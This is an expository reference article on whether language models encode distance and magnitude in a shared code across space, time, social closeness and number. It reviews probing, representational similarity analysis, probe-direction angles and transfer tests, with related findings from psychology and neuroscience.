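# Shared and transferable representations of distance and magnitude in language models

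## Distance, magnitude and the question of a common code

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Text is full of facts about where places are, when things happened, how long they lasted and how many of something there were, and a model has to encode some of these facts as numbers inside the network to predict text well. Researchers can read part of this information back out, but they have not settled whether the model uses one common code for all these kinds of quantity or a separate code for each. Another open question is whether social closeness, the difference between a friend and a stranger, belongs with these quantities, since people describe it in the same words as space ("close", "distant").

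A domain is one kind of quantity (location, date, duration, number, social closeness). The idea that several domains share a code comes from psychology and neuroscience and is older than language models. Testing it on a language model requires different tools, which are simple enough to describe first.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a long place name may take several. Each token becomes a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. A token's vector after a layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Because the updates draw on earlier tokens, the hidden state on the last token of "Great Barrier Reef" can carry information about the whole name, not just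 "Reef".

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, relied on this. They ran thousands of names through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and saved the hidden state on the last token of each name at every layer. With *n* names and *d* numbers per hidden state, one layer yields a table *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns. Call the known answers *Y* (the year of an event, say, or the latitude and longitude of a town). A linear probe is the set of weights *W* that best turns *A* into *Y*:

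$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit almost any set of answers by accident. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on all but one of the training items, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for each item.

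A fitted probe's prediction for a new name is a weighted sum of the numbers in that name's hidden state. For a single quantity, the weights form one vector, called the probe direction, and the prediction depends only on how far the hidden state lies along this direction. Latitude and longitude need two directions, which together span a two-dimensional subspace. Researchers restrict the probe to weighted sums because a more flexible probe might compute the quantity from other information in the hidden state, whereas a linear probe can only read off what already lies along some direction.

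A probe can memorise its training items, so the score that counts is the one on held-out items, names that played no part in the fitting. Researchers mostly report one of two scores. R-squared compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy guesser who answers with the average every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

An R-squared of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average. On held-out items it can fall below 0. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) ignores the sizes of the values and measures only how well the probe orders the items. Suppose the true values are 10, 100 and 1,000 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, while R-squared is about −0.67. This difference is important when testing transfer, which means applying a probe fitted on one domain, unchanged, to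 another. A probe fitted on kilometres can't get the units right for years, so we would learn little from a poor R-squared, but the probe might still get the order right.

A high score on held-out items shows that the information can be read out, but not that the model uses it. *More than Correlation* (2023) explains in its review of earlier work that researchers test for use through interventions, in which they alter the hidden state during a run and check whether the output changes.

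### Coordinates, magnitudes and distances

The literature often conflates three things that a probe might decode. A coordinate is a position on a scale, such as the year 1969 or a latitude of 64 degrees north. A magnitude is how much of something there is, such as 5 kilometres, 200 people or three hours. Magnitudes have a true zero, so one can be twice another, which makes no sense for calendar years. A distance is the separation between two positions. Distances behave like magnitudes, but they are calculated by subtracting one coordinate from another and dropping the sign, so 1980 and 2020 are both twenty years from 2000.

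That lost sign causes trouble for linear probes. Take a set of years that lie symmetrically around a reference year *r*, and write *u* for the year minus *r*. The covariance between the year and its distance from *r* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u, |u|) = E[u|u|] - E[u]\,E[|u|]$$

By symmetry, every value of *u* has a partner −*u*. The product *u*|*u*| has opposite signs for the two partners, so its average is zero, as is the average of *u*. Both terms of the covariance are therefore zero, and the year has no linear correlation with its distance from the reference year, even though the year determines that distance exactly.

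Now suppose a hidden state carries the year perfectly along one direction, and carries nothing else that bears on distance. A linear probe can only make predictions of the form *a* + *b* × year. With zero covariance between year and distance, the best choice of *b* is zero, so the probe predicts the average distance for every item and R-squared is 0. A model with a perfect linear code for years can therefore fail a linear probe for distance from now. The hidden state still contains the information needed to work out distance, but it has no direction along which distance itself increases. A later layer could well compute one, since layers are not limited to weighted sums.

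It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer a code for distance from a probe that uses only the year. If the reference is 2000 and the test years are 1960, 1980, 2000, 2020 and 2040, the distances are 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40, and their correlation with the year is zero. Without 2040, the correlation is −0.63, and a probe with access only to the year can reach an R-squared of 0.40. Without 2020 as well, every year is at or before the reference, so the correlation is −1 and R-squared is 1. Changing the test items, with no change to the model, has taken the apparent evidence for a distance code from none to perfect.

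Historical events all lie on one side of the present, so a probe that predicts how long ago they happened may be decoding the calendar year with the sign reversed. The same problem can arise with places, even though they vary in two dimensions. If towns are spread evenly around a reference city, neither latitude nor longitude correlates with distance from it, but if they all lie to the north, latitude will account for much of the variation in distance.

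Distance also depends on a reference point. For a person, the natural one is their own location at the present moment. A language model has no such obvious reference point, because its training text comes from many years and places, and a prompt may not specify a date or location. An experimenter therefore has to choose which date counts as "now" before testing whether a model encodes "distance from now".

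### Walsh's theory of magnitude

In 2003 the neuroscientist Vincent Walsh proposed A Theory of Magnitude (ATOM), which holds that the human brain processes space, time, number and other magnitudes in one general system, mainly in the parietal cortex, using a common metric. His argument started from action. To catch a ball, a person has to combine how far away it is, how soon it will arrive and how big it is, and a common metric would make this easier. *Compatibility between Physical Stimulus Size and Left-right Responses* explains that the theory predicts that when people process two magnitudes at once, one should interfere with the other, with more in one domain going with more in the other.

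A fair amount of evidence supports Walsh's view. The findings listed in *Independent adaptation mechanisms for numerosity and size perception* include that rapid eye movements compress both perceived time and perceived space, and that the size of a number influences how wide people open their hand to grasp something. Brain-imaging studies have found overlapping activity for each pair of space, time and number. According to *Gradient Organization of Space, Time, and Numbers in the Brain*, the overlap extends beyond the parietal cortex to frontal and insular regions.

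Overlap in a region is weak evidence for a common metric, though, since two separate codes can occupy the same patch of cortex. *Independent adaptation mechanisms* argues against a common sense of magnitude on behavioural grounds. It used adaptation, the shift in judgement that follows long exposure to a stimulus, and found that number and size adapt independently. It also uses supermarket queues to show why the issue is hard to settle. The slowest queue is usually also the longest, the densest and the one with the most people in it. A shopper could use any of these to pick a queue, so four separate systems would look much like one from the outside. Text describes the same world, with the same correlations, so an experimenter working on a language model faces the same problem.

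ATOM is a theory of magnitude, of more and less, so it gives no particular reason to expect a year and a latitude, taken as positions, to share a code. Its core domains are space, time and number, and do not include friendship.

### Construal level theory

In construal level theory, social closeness is a matter of distance. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out the best-known form of the theory in 2010. Its central idea is psychological distance, which *Climate Change From a Distance* defines as the perceived distance between oneself and some object, event or person. There are four kinds: distance in time, distance in space, social distance, and hypothetical distance, which is how unlikely or unreal something seems.

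The theory makes two claims. The first, which bears on a common code, is that the four kinds of distance are interrelated and combine into what *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* calls a unified perception of distance. The second is that people think about distant things more abstractly. For example, they think of a wedding a year away as a celebration of a couple's love, but when the wedding is tomorrow they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Most of the experimental literature, including the large replication, concerns the second claim.

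Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, collected usable data from 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four experiments, one per kind of distance, and then to a close or a distant condition. The time and space experiments replicated well-known studies from 1998 and 2006. The team found no suitable original for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same design. All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire on which people choose between a concrete description of an action (how one does it) and an abstract one (why one does it). Effects are given as *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and positive values support the theory.

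| Kind of distance | Original effect | Replication effect | Replication effect, allowing for valence | Difference in felt distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.22 |
| Social | no original | −0.27 | 0.006 | 1.58 |
| Likelihood | no original | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.98 |

Only the effect for time was in the predicted direction with a 95 percent confidence interval that excluded zero, and it barely did (0.003 to 0.16). The last column comes from a check in which participants rated how close or distant the scenarios from another of the experiments felt. They clearly felt the difference, but it had little effect on how abstractly people thought, at least on this questionnaire. Earlier studies had a median sample of 70 people, too few to detect effects this small.

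The result for social distance was the opposite of the one predicted. This happened because the questionnaire's abstract descriptions tend to be more positive than its concrete ones, and people choose more positive descriptions for those they are close to. When Calderon and colleagues accounted for this difference in valence (how positive or negative a description sounds), the effect disappeared. People tend to like those they are close to, so anyone looking for a code for social distance, in a brain or in a language model, has to separate closeness from liking.

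*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory. It objects to the inclusion of inattentive participants and non-native speakers, to poor translations, and to weak or confusing manipulations. It also offers a reanalysis and a new study, both of which show an effect of distance in time. Some of these objections have force, but inattention doesn't explain much. When Calderon and colleagues excluded the roughly 17 percent of participants who failed a comprehension check, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, though its interval now just included zero. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, and argues against reading the results as a plain success or failure for the theory.

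The link between distance and abstraction is therefore in dispute. A case can still be made for distance in time, but there is very little support for the other three kinds. The replication did not test the separate claim that the four kinds of distance share something, which could be true even if distance has no effect on abstraction.

### A classifier trained on one kind of distance and tested on another

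Parkinson, Liu and Wheatley (2014), in *A Common Cortical Metric for Spatial, Temporal, and Social Distance*, tested the sharing claim much more directly. They scanned people making three kinds of judgement with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In the spatial trials, participants saw photographs of objects nearer to or further from the viewer. In the temporal trials, they read phrases about the immediate or remote future, such as "decades from now", and in the social trials, they saw photographs of their friends and acquaintances.

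Parkinson and colleagues trained a classifier to tell near from far using patterns of brain activity in one domain, then applied the same decision boundary to each of the other two, covering every pairing of training and test domain. If a boundary learned on bread rolls at different distances also sorts friends from acquaintances, the activity patterns must have something in common across the two tasks. In the right inferior parietal lobule, a region towards the back of the brain, the classifier performed above chance in every pairing. Hughes (2014), in *How Our Brains Go the Distance*, put its accuracy at about 70 percent, where guessing would give 50. Parkinson and colleagues also found that similarities between activity patterns in this region followed participants' own judgements of spatial distance, soonness and familiarity.

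This finding makes a common code for distance a serious hypothesis, and its design is the model for later tests of transfer. But the sample was only 15 adults, and the classifier made a two-way choice between near and far, which is not enough to establish a shared scale. Near things may also matter more to the person in the scanner. In Hughes's article, Wheatley described the brain's judgement of proximity as the question "why should I care?", and a classifier that detected personal relevance would transfer between domains just as well as one that detected distance.

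All the distances in the study were also egocentric, meaning measured from the participant. The result is therefore not evidence about coordinates or about allocentric distances, which are measured between two things regardless of where the observer stands. According to an abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events*, no earlier study of these domains had deliberately varied egocentric and allocentric frames, and the degree of overlap between spatial and non-spatial processing is poorly understood.

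### Three views of language models

There are three main views of how language models might represent distance and magnitude. The first is that the same directions in hidden-state space carry distance or magnitude in many domains, so a probe fitted on kilometres would also put durations, or degrees of friendship, in roughly the right order. The second is that each domain has its own axis and the axes share only their shape, with items spaced in the same pattern along each. The third is that models have no general code for quantity and compare quantities by rules tied to surface form, meaning the digits, units and wording used to state them.

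## How sharing between domains is tested

There are five ways to test whether two domains share a code. From weakest to strongest, they are fitting a probe in each domain, comparing the pattern of distances among items, measuring the angle between the two probe directions, transferring a probe from one domain to the other, and transferring an intervention. A positive result on a stronger test rules out more alternatives, but negative results can't be ranked in this order. For example, with only ten or twelve items per domain, the angle between the probe directions can suggest that the code isn't shared even when the two domains share their axis completely.

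### A probe in each domain

If one probe can read lengths from a model's hidden states and another can read durations, the hidden states contain both quantities but may encode them in unrelated ways. Fitting both probes is still a necessary first step, because a probe that fails in its own domain can't be used to test transfer to the other.

A probe can also score well by overfitting. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a probe for the logarithm of 26 numbers on hidden states with 4,096 dimensions. R-squared was 1.0 at every layer because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit any 26 values, so the fit was useless for choosing a layer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), probes for the size of numerals reached an R-squared above 0.998 on one dataset, but the paper attributes some of this precision to overfitting to very specific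 prompt formats.

A good score also doesn't establish which quantity the probe has found. *The Other Mind* (2025) fitted probes for three measures of the distance between two years, including a logarithmic one and one that counts the character edits between the two numerals. Years that are far apart usually differ in more digits, so a probe for one of these measures will partly predict the others.

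### Is a linear probe evidence of a linear representation?

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They therefore object to the common inference that a successful probe shows the network has learned the quantity as one of its own axes.

Each output of such a network is some arbitrary curved function of the input. Given enough of these functions, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, much as enough sine waves can add up to almost any smooth curve. A linear probe is just such a weighted sum. If the probe has to decode *k* quantities, then with probability at least 1 − δ some linear probe will have a mean squared error of at most ε once the number of random features *d* satisfies

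$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

Here *K* is an upper limit on the size of each feature, and *R* measures how complicated the quantities are as functions of the input. The bound is finite, so for any quantity that is smooth in this sense, a random network works if it is wide enough.

Two very different networks are therefore compatible with a high probe score. In what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the quantities lie along straight axes and account for most of the variance in the features. In a kernel machine, the quantities are readable but make up a small part of a much larger curved structure. The paper proposes three measurements to tell these apart:

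- Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards. It predicts the features from the quantities and reports the share of the features' variance that this explains.
- Spectral concentration asks whether the directions in which the features vary most are themselves linear functions of the quantities.
- Out-of-distribution generalisation fits a probe in one condition and tests it in another, which is a form of transfer.

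Forward and reverse scores can differ widely. If a representation contains two quantities and 998 unrelated features, all with the same variance, a probe can read the two quantities with an R-squared of 1, even though they explain only 0.2% of the total variance.

Kutluozen and colleagues first checked the measurements in a simulation where they knew the two underlying quantities. Linear decoding was nearly perfect from an untrained network about 100 units wide, as good as from a trained one. But at a width of 1,024, reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to report the quantities, and 0.99 for one trained with an added penalty on large weights.

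To test real image networks, they then drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles, with the same layouts in both, and fitted probes for the positions of the people and animals. On DINOv3, an image network from Meta, the probes reached an R-squared of 0.88, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. The untrained network's score rose to 0.66 when they used cross-validation to choose the penalty on the probe's weights. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one. Training clearly increased both measures, but even in the trained network the positions explained only about a third of the most variance that any twelve quantities could explain.

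Results were similar for transfer between the two styles. Predictions correlated with true positions at 0.65 for the trained network and 0.23 for the untrained one, down from 0.91 and 0.51 within a single style. But an untrained CLIP, a network for matching images with captions, transferred almost as well as the trained version (0.31 against 0.34), and an untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one (0.46 against 0.27). Researchers therefore need to compare even successful transfer with an untrained network before attributing it to learning.

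All these experiments used vision models, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models, including the published probe directions for space and time, to future work. The objection is probably stronger for written quantities than for place names. The size of "5 kilometres" is a fairly simple function of a digit and a unit, so a probe could well recover it from random features, but the latitude of Reykjavik is not a smooth function of the letters in its name, so the features of an untrained network are of little use for place names outside the probe's training data. A low reverse score also doesn't count against sharing, since two domains can share an axis that carries only a small part of the variance in each.

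### Comparing the pattern of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ignores directions altogether. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which credits the method to Kriegeskorte and colleagues in 2008, describes it as a measure of how far two spaces have the same pattern of similarities between pairs of items. The researcher computes the distance between the hidden states of every pair of items, sets out a second table of distances for the same pairs, and correlates the two. The second table can come from a hypothesis or from another domain. *Context Is King* (2026) gives the usual formula, where *D* holds the distances among hidden states and *T* the predicted ones:

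$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{D_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{T_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Cacioli applied RSA to 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 lengths from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. He tested whether distances among hidden states follow differences between the values or differences between their logarithms. For numbers in Llama-3-8B, at the layers where the fit was best, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for logarithmic differences and 0.51 to 0.69 for plain differences. Logarithmic differences fit better than plain ones at all 16 layers he examined, in all three domains and both of his main models.

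The 26 numbers form 325 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each number appears in 25 of them. Cacioli therefore used a Mantel test, which shuffles the item labels thousands of times and recomputes the correlation each time to show what correlations chance alone would produce.

His result suggests that the representations of numbers, durations and lengths have the same shape, each compressed towards the large end. It isn't evidence that they share directions, because rotating all the hidden states for durations into dimensions that lengths never use would leave the distances between those states, and therefore the RSA score, unchanged.

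Two domains can also easily get a high RSA score when compared with each other. If ten lengths are evenly spaced on one straight line and ten durations on another, the two tables of distances match perfectly, and reversing the order of the durations doesn't change this. RSA therefore can't distinguish a model that encodes far places like remote times from one that encodes far places like recent times.

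The comparison also needs a rule for pairing items, since 5 kilometres has no natural counterpart among durations such as three hours or three days. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the same numbers, 1 to 9, across different tasks and between digits and words. For items from different domains, the obvious rule is to pair them by rank, but that builds part of the expected order into the comparison.

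A stricter version of RSA uses the distances between items from different domains. If space and time share an axis, the hidden state for a far place should be closer to the hidden state for a remote date than to the one for a recent date. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* applied a similar test to brain activity, treating a spatial and a conceptual domain as though they occupied one space. One group of participants showed a positive match between 630 and 810 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared, while the other showed a weak trend in the opposite direction. In a language model, researchers would first have to subtract each domain's average hidden state, because the general difference between places and dates would otherwise dominate the distances.

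Most RSA studies average each item's hidden states over several sentences. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that these averages can fall along a line even when the individual tokens scatter widely around it. A clean pattern among the averages may therefore overstate how well ordered the hidden states are in any one sentence.

### The angle between two probe directions

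Unlike RSA scores, probe directions depend on which dimensions the model uses for a domain. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√*d* in size, or 0.026 in 1,536 dimensions.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba. He fitted separate probes for rank among the ten digits, the twelve months and a set of size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The cosine between any two of the three probe directions was below 0.2 in absolute value at every layer. Singh concluded that the model represents each domain along its own axis, but he didn't test whether a probe fitted on one domain predicts rank in another.

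The trouble with a plain cosine is that it counts every dimension equally. A probe's predictions depend only on the dimensions in which the test items actually vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, weight the dimensions accordingly. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target domain's hidden states, their measure is

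$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

In one study, researchers trained probes on 24 binary classification datasets, such as true versus false statements, and tested each probe on the other datasets from the same field. A linear fit on the weighted cosine predicted the transferred probes' performance with an R-squared of at least 0.93 in every condition. With the plain cosine, R-squared ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

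The weighted cosine requires labelled items from the target domain, and a researcher who has those could run the transfer test instead, so its value is in explaining why some probes transfer and others don't. It has not been tested on graded quantities such as distance, and it predicts less well (an R-squared of 0.79) when the target's direction is the difference between the two class averages.

The plain cosine sometimes predicts transfer better. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), it correlated at 0.86 with transfer between datasets, though over only six pairs. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves, for a simple case, that a probe separating squares from circles among red shapes transfers to blue shapes exactly to the extent that the direction from circle to square is the same in both colours. Both papers compare the directions between the averages of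 two classes, whereas Singh compares the weights of probes fitted on about a dozen items each, which are very noisy.

### A worked example: low cosine, successful transfer

The following calculation is this reference's own and comes from none of the sources. It assumes that two domains share exactly one axis, *u*, and nothing else. The hidden state of item *i*, measured from its domain's average, is

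$$h_i = a\,s_i\,u + \varepsilon_i$$

where *s*ᵢ is the item's value on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, *a* is the strength of the shared axis, and εᵢ is noise specific to that item. The noise has total variance *D* and is isotropic, meaning that it spreads evenly over all *d* dimensions. Take *n* = 10 items per domain, *d* = 1,536 (the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden states) and *a*² equal to 2 percent of *D*.

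Many probes fit ten items perfectly in so many dimensions, so take the one with the smallest weights. The noise vectors of different items are almost at right angles to each other, which makes this probe very nearly proportional to

$$\sum_i s_i h_i = n\,a\,u + \sum_i s_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The first part has squared length *n*²*a*² and is the same in both domains. The second has squared length of about *nD* and is unrelated between them. The cosine between the two domains' probes is therefore about

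$$\frac{n^2a^2}{n^2a^2 + nD} = \frac{n a^2}{n a^2 + D} = \frac{0.2}{1.2} \approx 0.17$$

One domain's probe, applied to new items from the other, gives predictions that correlate with the true values at about 0.9. The squared cosine between the probe and *u* is also 0.17, so the probe picks up a signal with variance 0.17*a*². The new items' noise has variance *D*/*d* along any single direction. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 0.17 × 0.02 × 1,536, or about 5.1, which gives a correlation of √(5.1/6.1).

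Most of the probe's length comes from noise in its ten training items. This does little harm to its performance on new items, because their noise is spread over 1,536 dimensions and very little of it falls along the probe. So two domains can share their axis completely, and a probe can transfer almost perfectly between them, even when the cosine is below 0.2.

Singh's cosines are thus equally compatible with shared and separate axes. Separate axes would give values within about 0.05 of zero in this setup, so a ceiling of 0.2 is too low to distinguish the two. More items would help, since 50 per domain would raise the expected cosine under sharing to 0.5.

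However, the example overstates transfer by assuming isotropic noise. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated that the hidden states they studied had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. If the noise in the example occupies only 100 dimensions, including *u*, the signal-to-noise ratio drops to about 0.33 and the correlation to about 0.5. The correlation could drop further if the target domain has a strong direction of its own that happens to overlap with the source's probe. Low transfer from a handful of items is therefore also weak evidence against sharing.

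### Transferring a probe

The transfer test results for every ordered pair of domains form a matrix. Each row is a source domain, where a probe is trained, and each column is a target domain, where it is tested. The diagonal holds each probe's score on held-out items from its own domain.

*Bipartite functional fractionation within the neural system for social cognition* applied Parkinson and colleagues' design to time and social closeness. A classifier trained on brain activity to tell whether people were thinking about their present or past self could also tell whether they were thinking about their mother or the queen. Training on mother and queen and testing on present and past self worked too. The cue words in the two tasks looked nothing alike, so the classifier could not have relied on their visual appearance.

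Transfer between two domains often works better in one direction than the other. *How Much is Left?* (2026) fitted probes for the number of tokens a model still had to write. Probes trained on natural-language datasets beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 transfers, while those trained on artificial counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28. A probe fitted on a narrow domain may rely on a feature that is predictive only in that domain, so averaging the two directions can hide the more useful result.

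#### Scoring by rank

*How Much is Left?* could score its probes by their error because every dataset measured length in tokens. Units usually differ between domains, and R-squared can be very low even when the units are the same. When Kutluozen and colleagues tested position probes trained on one drawing style on the other, R-squared fell as low as −58.8, although predictions and true positions correlated at 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other. The probes put positions in roughly the right order but on the wrong scale. After the researchers rescaled the predictions using half of the target images, R-squared was 0.16 and 0.31.

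Rescaling corrects for differences in units but still assumes a linear relation between the two scales. Rank correlation doesn't, so it is suitable when one domain might be logarithmic and the other not. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which end of each scale counts as "far" or "more". A correlation of −0.8 means that the order is largely reversed, and an experimenter who changes the sign afterwards has abandoned the hypothesis of a common code for distance.

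Rank correlations from few items are also noisy. If the true correlation is zero, the standard deviation of the measured correlation is 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.33 for 10 items and 0.10 for 100.

#### Baselines

The score in any one cell means little without three comparisons. For the first, the researcher shuffles the source values among the items, refits the probe, transfers it and repeats this many times. The resulting scores show what the fitting procedure produces when the source labels carry no information.

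A second baseline replaces the probe with random directions. If the target's hidden states lie close to a single line along which the target quantity increases, projecting them onto almost any direction will put the items in perfect order, forwards or backwards. A probe from an unrelated domain would then have a one in two chance of scoring close to +1. Comparing the probe's score with the scores of many random directions reveals this problem.

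The ceiling for a transferred probe is the score of the target's own probe on held-out items. A transferred probe with a rank correlation of 0.4 is close to the ceiling if the target's own probe reaches 0.45, but misses most of the information if the target's own probe reaches 0.95. The source's probe also needs to be scored on held-out items from its own domain. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested grammar probes on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 languages and found that four languages' probes scored at or below chance in their own language, so their transfer scores were meaningless.

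#### When transfer fails, and when it succeeds too easily

Researchers usually interpret probes that work within domains but not between them as evidence of separate codes. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* relies on this interpretation. Its classifiers for brain activity during confidence judgements worked within a perceptual task and within a memory task, but did no better than chance when trained on one task and tested on the other.

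Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues object that failed transfer may only mean the probe missed a shared direction. Their probes for true statements worked across five kinds of truth, such as logical and fictional truth, but were close to chance on answers in which a model had gone along with a user's mistaken belief. A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) similarly reports that a probe trained on one question-and-answer dataset did worse than chance on a second, although a probe trained on the second was almost perfect there. The two probes' directions had a cosine of 0.08. Training on several datasets together again improved transfer.

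A probe trained jointly on several domains can succeed even if the domains don't share a code. Suppose each of four domains has its own axis, at right angles to the others. The sum of the four axes is a single direction that orders the items in every domain correctly, and a jointly trained probe can find it. A better test is to train the probe on three domains and test it on the fourth, where it should succeed if the domains share an axis but score at chance if their axes are separate. Training on three domains also makes the probe less noisy than training on one.

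Successful transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes for deception transferred perfectly among geography, science and history, but the paper acknowledges that they may have detected the surface structure of its prompts. Transfer may also occur because quantities are correlated in the world, as when distant places are less familiar. Researchers can remove some of this effect with partial correlation, which tests whether the transferred prediction still follows the target after controlling for a known confound.

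### Transferring an intervention

An intervention tests whether the model uses a representation, as well as whether the representation can be read out. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction fitted on one domain to the hidden state while the model answers a question from another domain, and records how the answer changes. If adding the direction for "further away" in space to the hidden state of one of two events makes the model more likely to call that event the more remote in time, the model must respond to that direction when it judges time.

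These results also form a matrix, as in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which reports the effects of interventions trained on one language and tested on another. The main baseline is again a random direction, this time of the same length as the fitted one, since any large enough push will disturb a model's output. *The Score Is Not the Structure* scores its interventions by how much more they achieve than random ones. Cacioli, who intervened on number comparisons only, also varied the strength of the push, because a real effect should grow with strength.

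A direction might also raise the probability of the word "more", and so appear to work in every domain. Reversing the question helps check for this. If a push along the direction makes an event seem more remote, the model should choose that event less often when asked which event was more recent.

A failed intervention doesn't invalidate a successful probe transfer, because a model can contain a shared direction without using it. For example, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that directions specific to one kind of truth steered their model better than the general direction did.

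### What the three views predict

The table below covers four domains, each with a scale that runs from less to more: space (near to far), time (recent to remote), social closeness (friend to stranger), and number (few to many). Rows show the domain a probe comes from, and columns show the domain it is tested on. Each off-diagonal entry gives the predictions of the three views in this order: one shared code, separate axes of the same shape, and rules tied to surface form. "High" means the probe does about as well as the target domain's own probe, "chance" means it does no better than a random direction, and "form" means the result is high only when the items in both domains use the same digits or words.

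| Source | Space | Time | Social closeness | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | own probe | high / chance / form | high / chance / form | high / chance / form |
| Time | high / chance / form | own probe | high / chance / form | high / chance / form |
| Social closeness | high / chance / form | high / chance / form | own probe | high / chance / chance |
| Number | high / chance / form | high / chance / form | high / chance / chance | own probe |

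A shared code might cover only some of the four domains. Walsh's theory suggests high transfer scores among space, time and number, but makes no prediction about social closeness. Construal level theory suggests the same for space, time and social closeness, and doesn't cover number. Transfer between number and social closeness is therefore the best place to look for a fully general code, because neither theory requires it and the two domains share few words.

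If each domain has its own axis, only the diagonal should be high. RSA scores between domains should still be high, so researchers who ran RSA alone could easily mistake this pattern for a shared code.

Rules tied to surface form are the hardest to recognise, since many experiments would produce the same matrix for them as for a shared code. "5 kilometres", "5 hours" and "5 people" all contain the same digit, so a probe for that digit will transfer perfectly among the three. Likewise, a "close" town and a "close" friend share a word. Experiments can distinguish the two explanations by using cases where the wording and the quantity disagree. For example, 900 metres is shorter than 2 kilometres even though 900 is the larger number, so a probe that tracks the digits will put the two lengths in the wrong order. The same check should be applied to the diagonal of the matrix, where a probe fitted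 on lengths in metres should still work for lengths in kilometres if the model encodes length itself.

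## What probes find for space and for time

All three views are compatible with the finding that language models encode where places are and when things happened in a way that linear probes can recover. But most of the evidence is about coordinates, and the views disagree about magnitudes and distances. For example, a probe that recovers Oslo's latitude doesn't show that the model encodes how far Oslo is from another city.

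### Latitude, longitude and year

In an early study from 2021, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard probed small language models and word embeddings (which give each word one fixed vector, whatever its context) for the coordinates of cities. They concluded that these models had learned only a limited amount of geography. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* attributes this to the models' small size. The largest model in the 2021 study had 345 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about 1/200 as many as the largest Llama-2 model.

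Gurnee and Tegmark got much better results in 2023 with Llama-2, which is now several generations old. They built three datasets of places and three of people, works and headlines with known dates. The probes predicted latitude and longitude for the places and a date for everything else, so the target was a coordinate in all six datasets.

Besides R-squared, they reported a measure they call proximity error, which for a given town is the share of places that the probe puts closer to the town's true position than it puts the town itself. A perfect score is 0, and guessing gives 0.5. They preferred it to an error in kilometres because a 500 km miss matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. The table gives results for the 70-billion-parameter model, with R-squared measured 60 percent of the way through its layers.

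| Dataset | Names | R-squared | Proximity error, ordinary test items | Proximity error, whole region or period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
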